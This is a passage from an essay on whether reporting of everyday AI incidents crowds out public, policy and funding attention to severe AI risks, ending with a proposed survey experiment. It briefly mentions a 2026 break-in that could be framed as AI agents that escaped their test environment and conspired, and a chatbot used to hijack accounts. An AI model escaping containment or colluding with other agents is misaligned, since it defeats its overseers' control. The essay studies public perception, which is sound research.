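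Even if people can worry about more than one risk at once, news outlets have limited space for prominent stories. In spring 2020, during the pandemic, Americans shared 80% less climate content on Facebook, according to *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022). Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires. This suggests that a severe risk can lose attention quickly and regain it when people connect an event with it.

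No study seems to have measured whether coverage of AI incidents displaces coverage of severe AI risks. Reporters covering the Hugging Face break-in quoted Cotra on AI takeover, so the two kinds of coverage overlapped. Reporters had less reason to mention extinction when covering the hijacking of Instagram accounts through Meta's chatbot. A researcher could count the articles about severe risks in the weeks before and after each incident, separating those that mention the incident from those that don't. If the number that don't mention it fell by more than the number that do rose, the incident would have displaced coverage of severe risks.

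Policymakers have limited time too, but they can address several AI risks in one law or order. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI followed the extinction warnings of spring 2023 and covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, has since said he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks groups concerned with safety and groups concerned with present harms have often benefited from each other's work, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

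A counterexample is Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with severe ones and one dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. The organizers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to addressing present harms. All of these cases followed warnings of extinction. In 2026, the break-in gave sponsors of bills on severe risks a new argument, so it seems to have strengthened concern about those risks rather than crowded it out. But we can't know which hearings Congress would have held without the break-in.

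Crowding out should be easiest to see in funding, because a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, raising the annual amount from about $114,000 to about $443,000. One funder's grants can't rule out cuts elsewhere, and foundations often plan grants long in advance. These grants also don't show how incidents affect funding. Researchers would have to check whether funders and AI companies moved money after July 2026 from research on losing control of future systems to securing present ones. Some projects, such as building test environments that agents can't escape, would count as both.

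### The missing experiment

Experiments on how people form views about severe AI risks are still scarce, and the existing ones mostly test arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), for example, surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a talk by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's coauthor. To test incidents, researchers could reverse Hoes and Gilardi's design and randomly assign people to read one of four articles:

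- an ordinary OpenAI product launch
- the hijacking of Instagram accounts through Meta's support chatbot
- the Hugging Face break-in as a story of agents that escaped and conspired
- the same break-in, with the same facts about the damage, as a story of a company that failed to secure or monitor its test

The article about the product launch would serve as the control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a similar control, giving some of its expert participants a WIRED article that did not mention extinction. A product launch would be more neutral than that article's topic, preventing malicious uses of AI, which might itself remind people of danger.

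Everyone would then rate their worry about severe risks and about present harms separately, and divide 100 points of government attention between them. The ratings would test for a finite pool of worry, and the points would show which risks participants want the government to prioritize. For example, someone whose worry rose from 6 to 7 out of 10 for severe risks and from 6 to 9 for present harms might give severe risks fewer points despite worrying about them more than before. Participants could also choose another article to read and divide a small donation between a group that studies loss of control and one that improves software security.

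If everyday failures draw attention away from severe risks, readers of the Instagram article should worry less about severe risks than readers of the product launch, or at least give them fewer points. If Mowshowitz is right, all three incident articles should raise both kinds of worry, or at least lower neither. If Khlaaf is right, readers of the "rogue" version of the break-in should blame OpenAI less and support basic security requirements less than readers of the other version. More than one of these predictions could come true. A hijacked chatbot might reduce fear of severe risks by making AI look incompetent, while an escaped agent might increase it by making AI look capable.

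The experiment would need roughly 19,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For that chance of detection, the true effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error. Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment had a standard error of 0.15, which corresponds to an effect of about 0.4 points, and detecting an effect half that size takes about four times as many people. Researchers could use a smaller sample if they asked participants the same questions a week before they saw the article and measured how much each person's answers changed. They could also ask again a month later to see whether any change had lasted.
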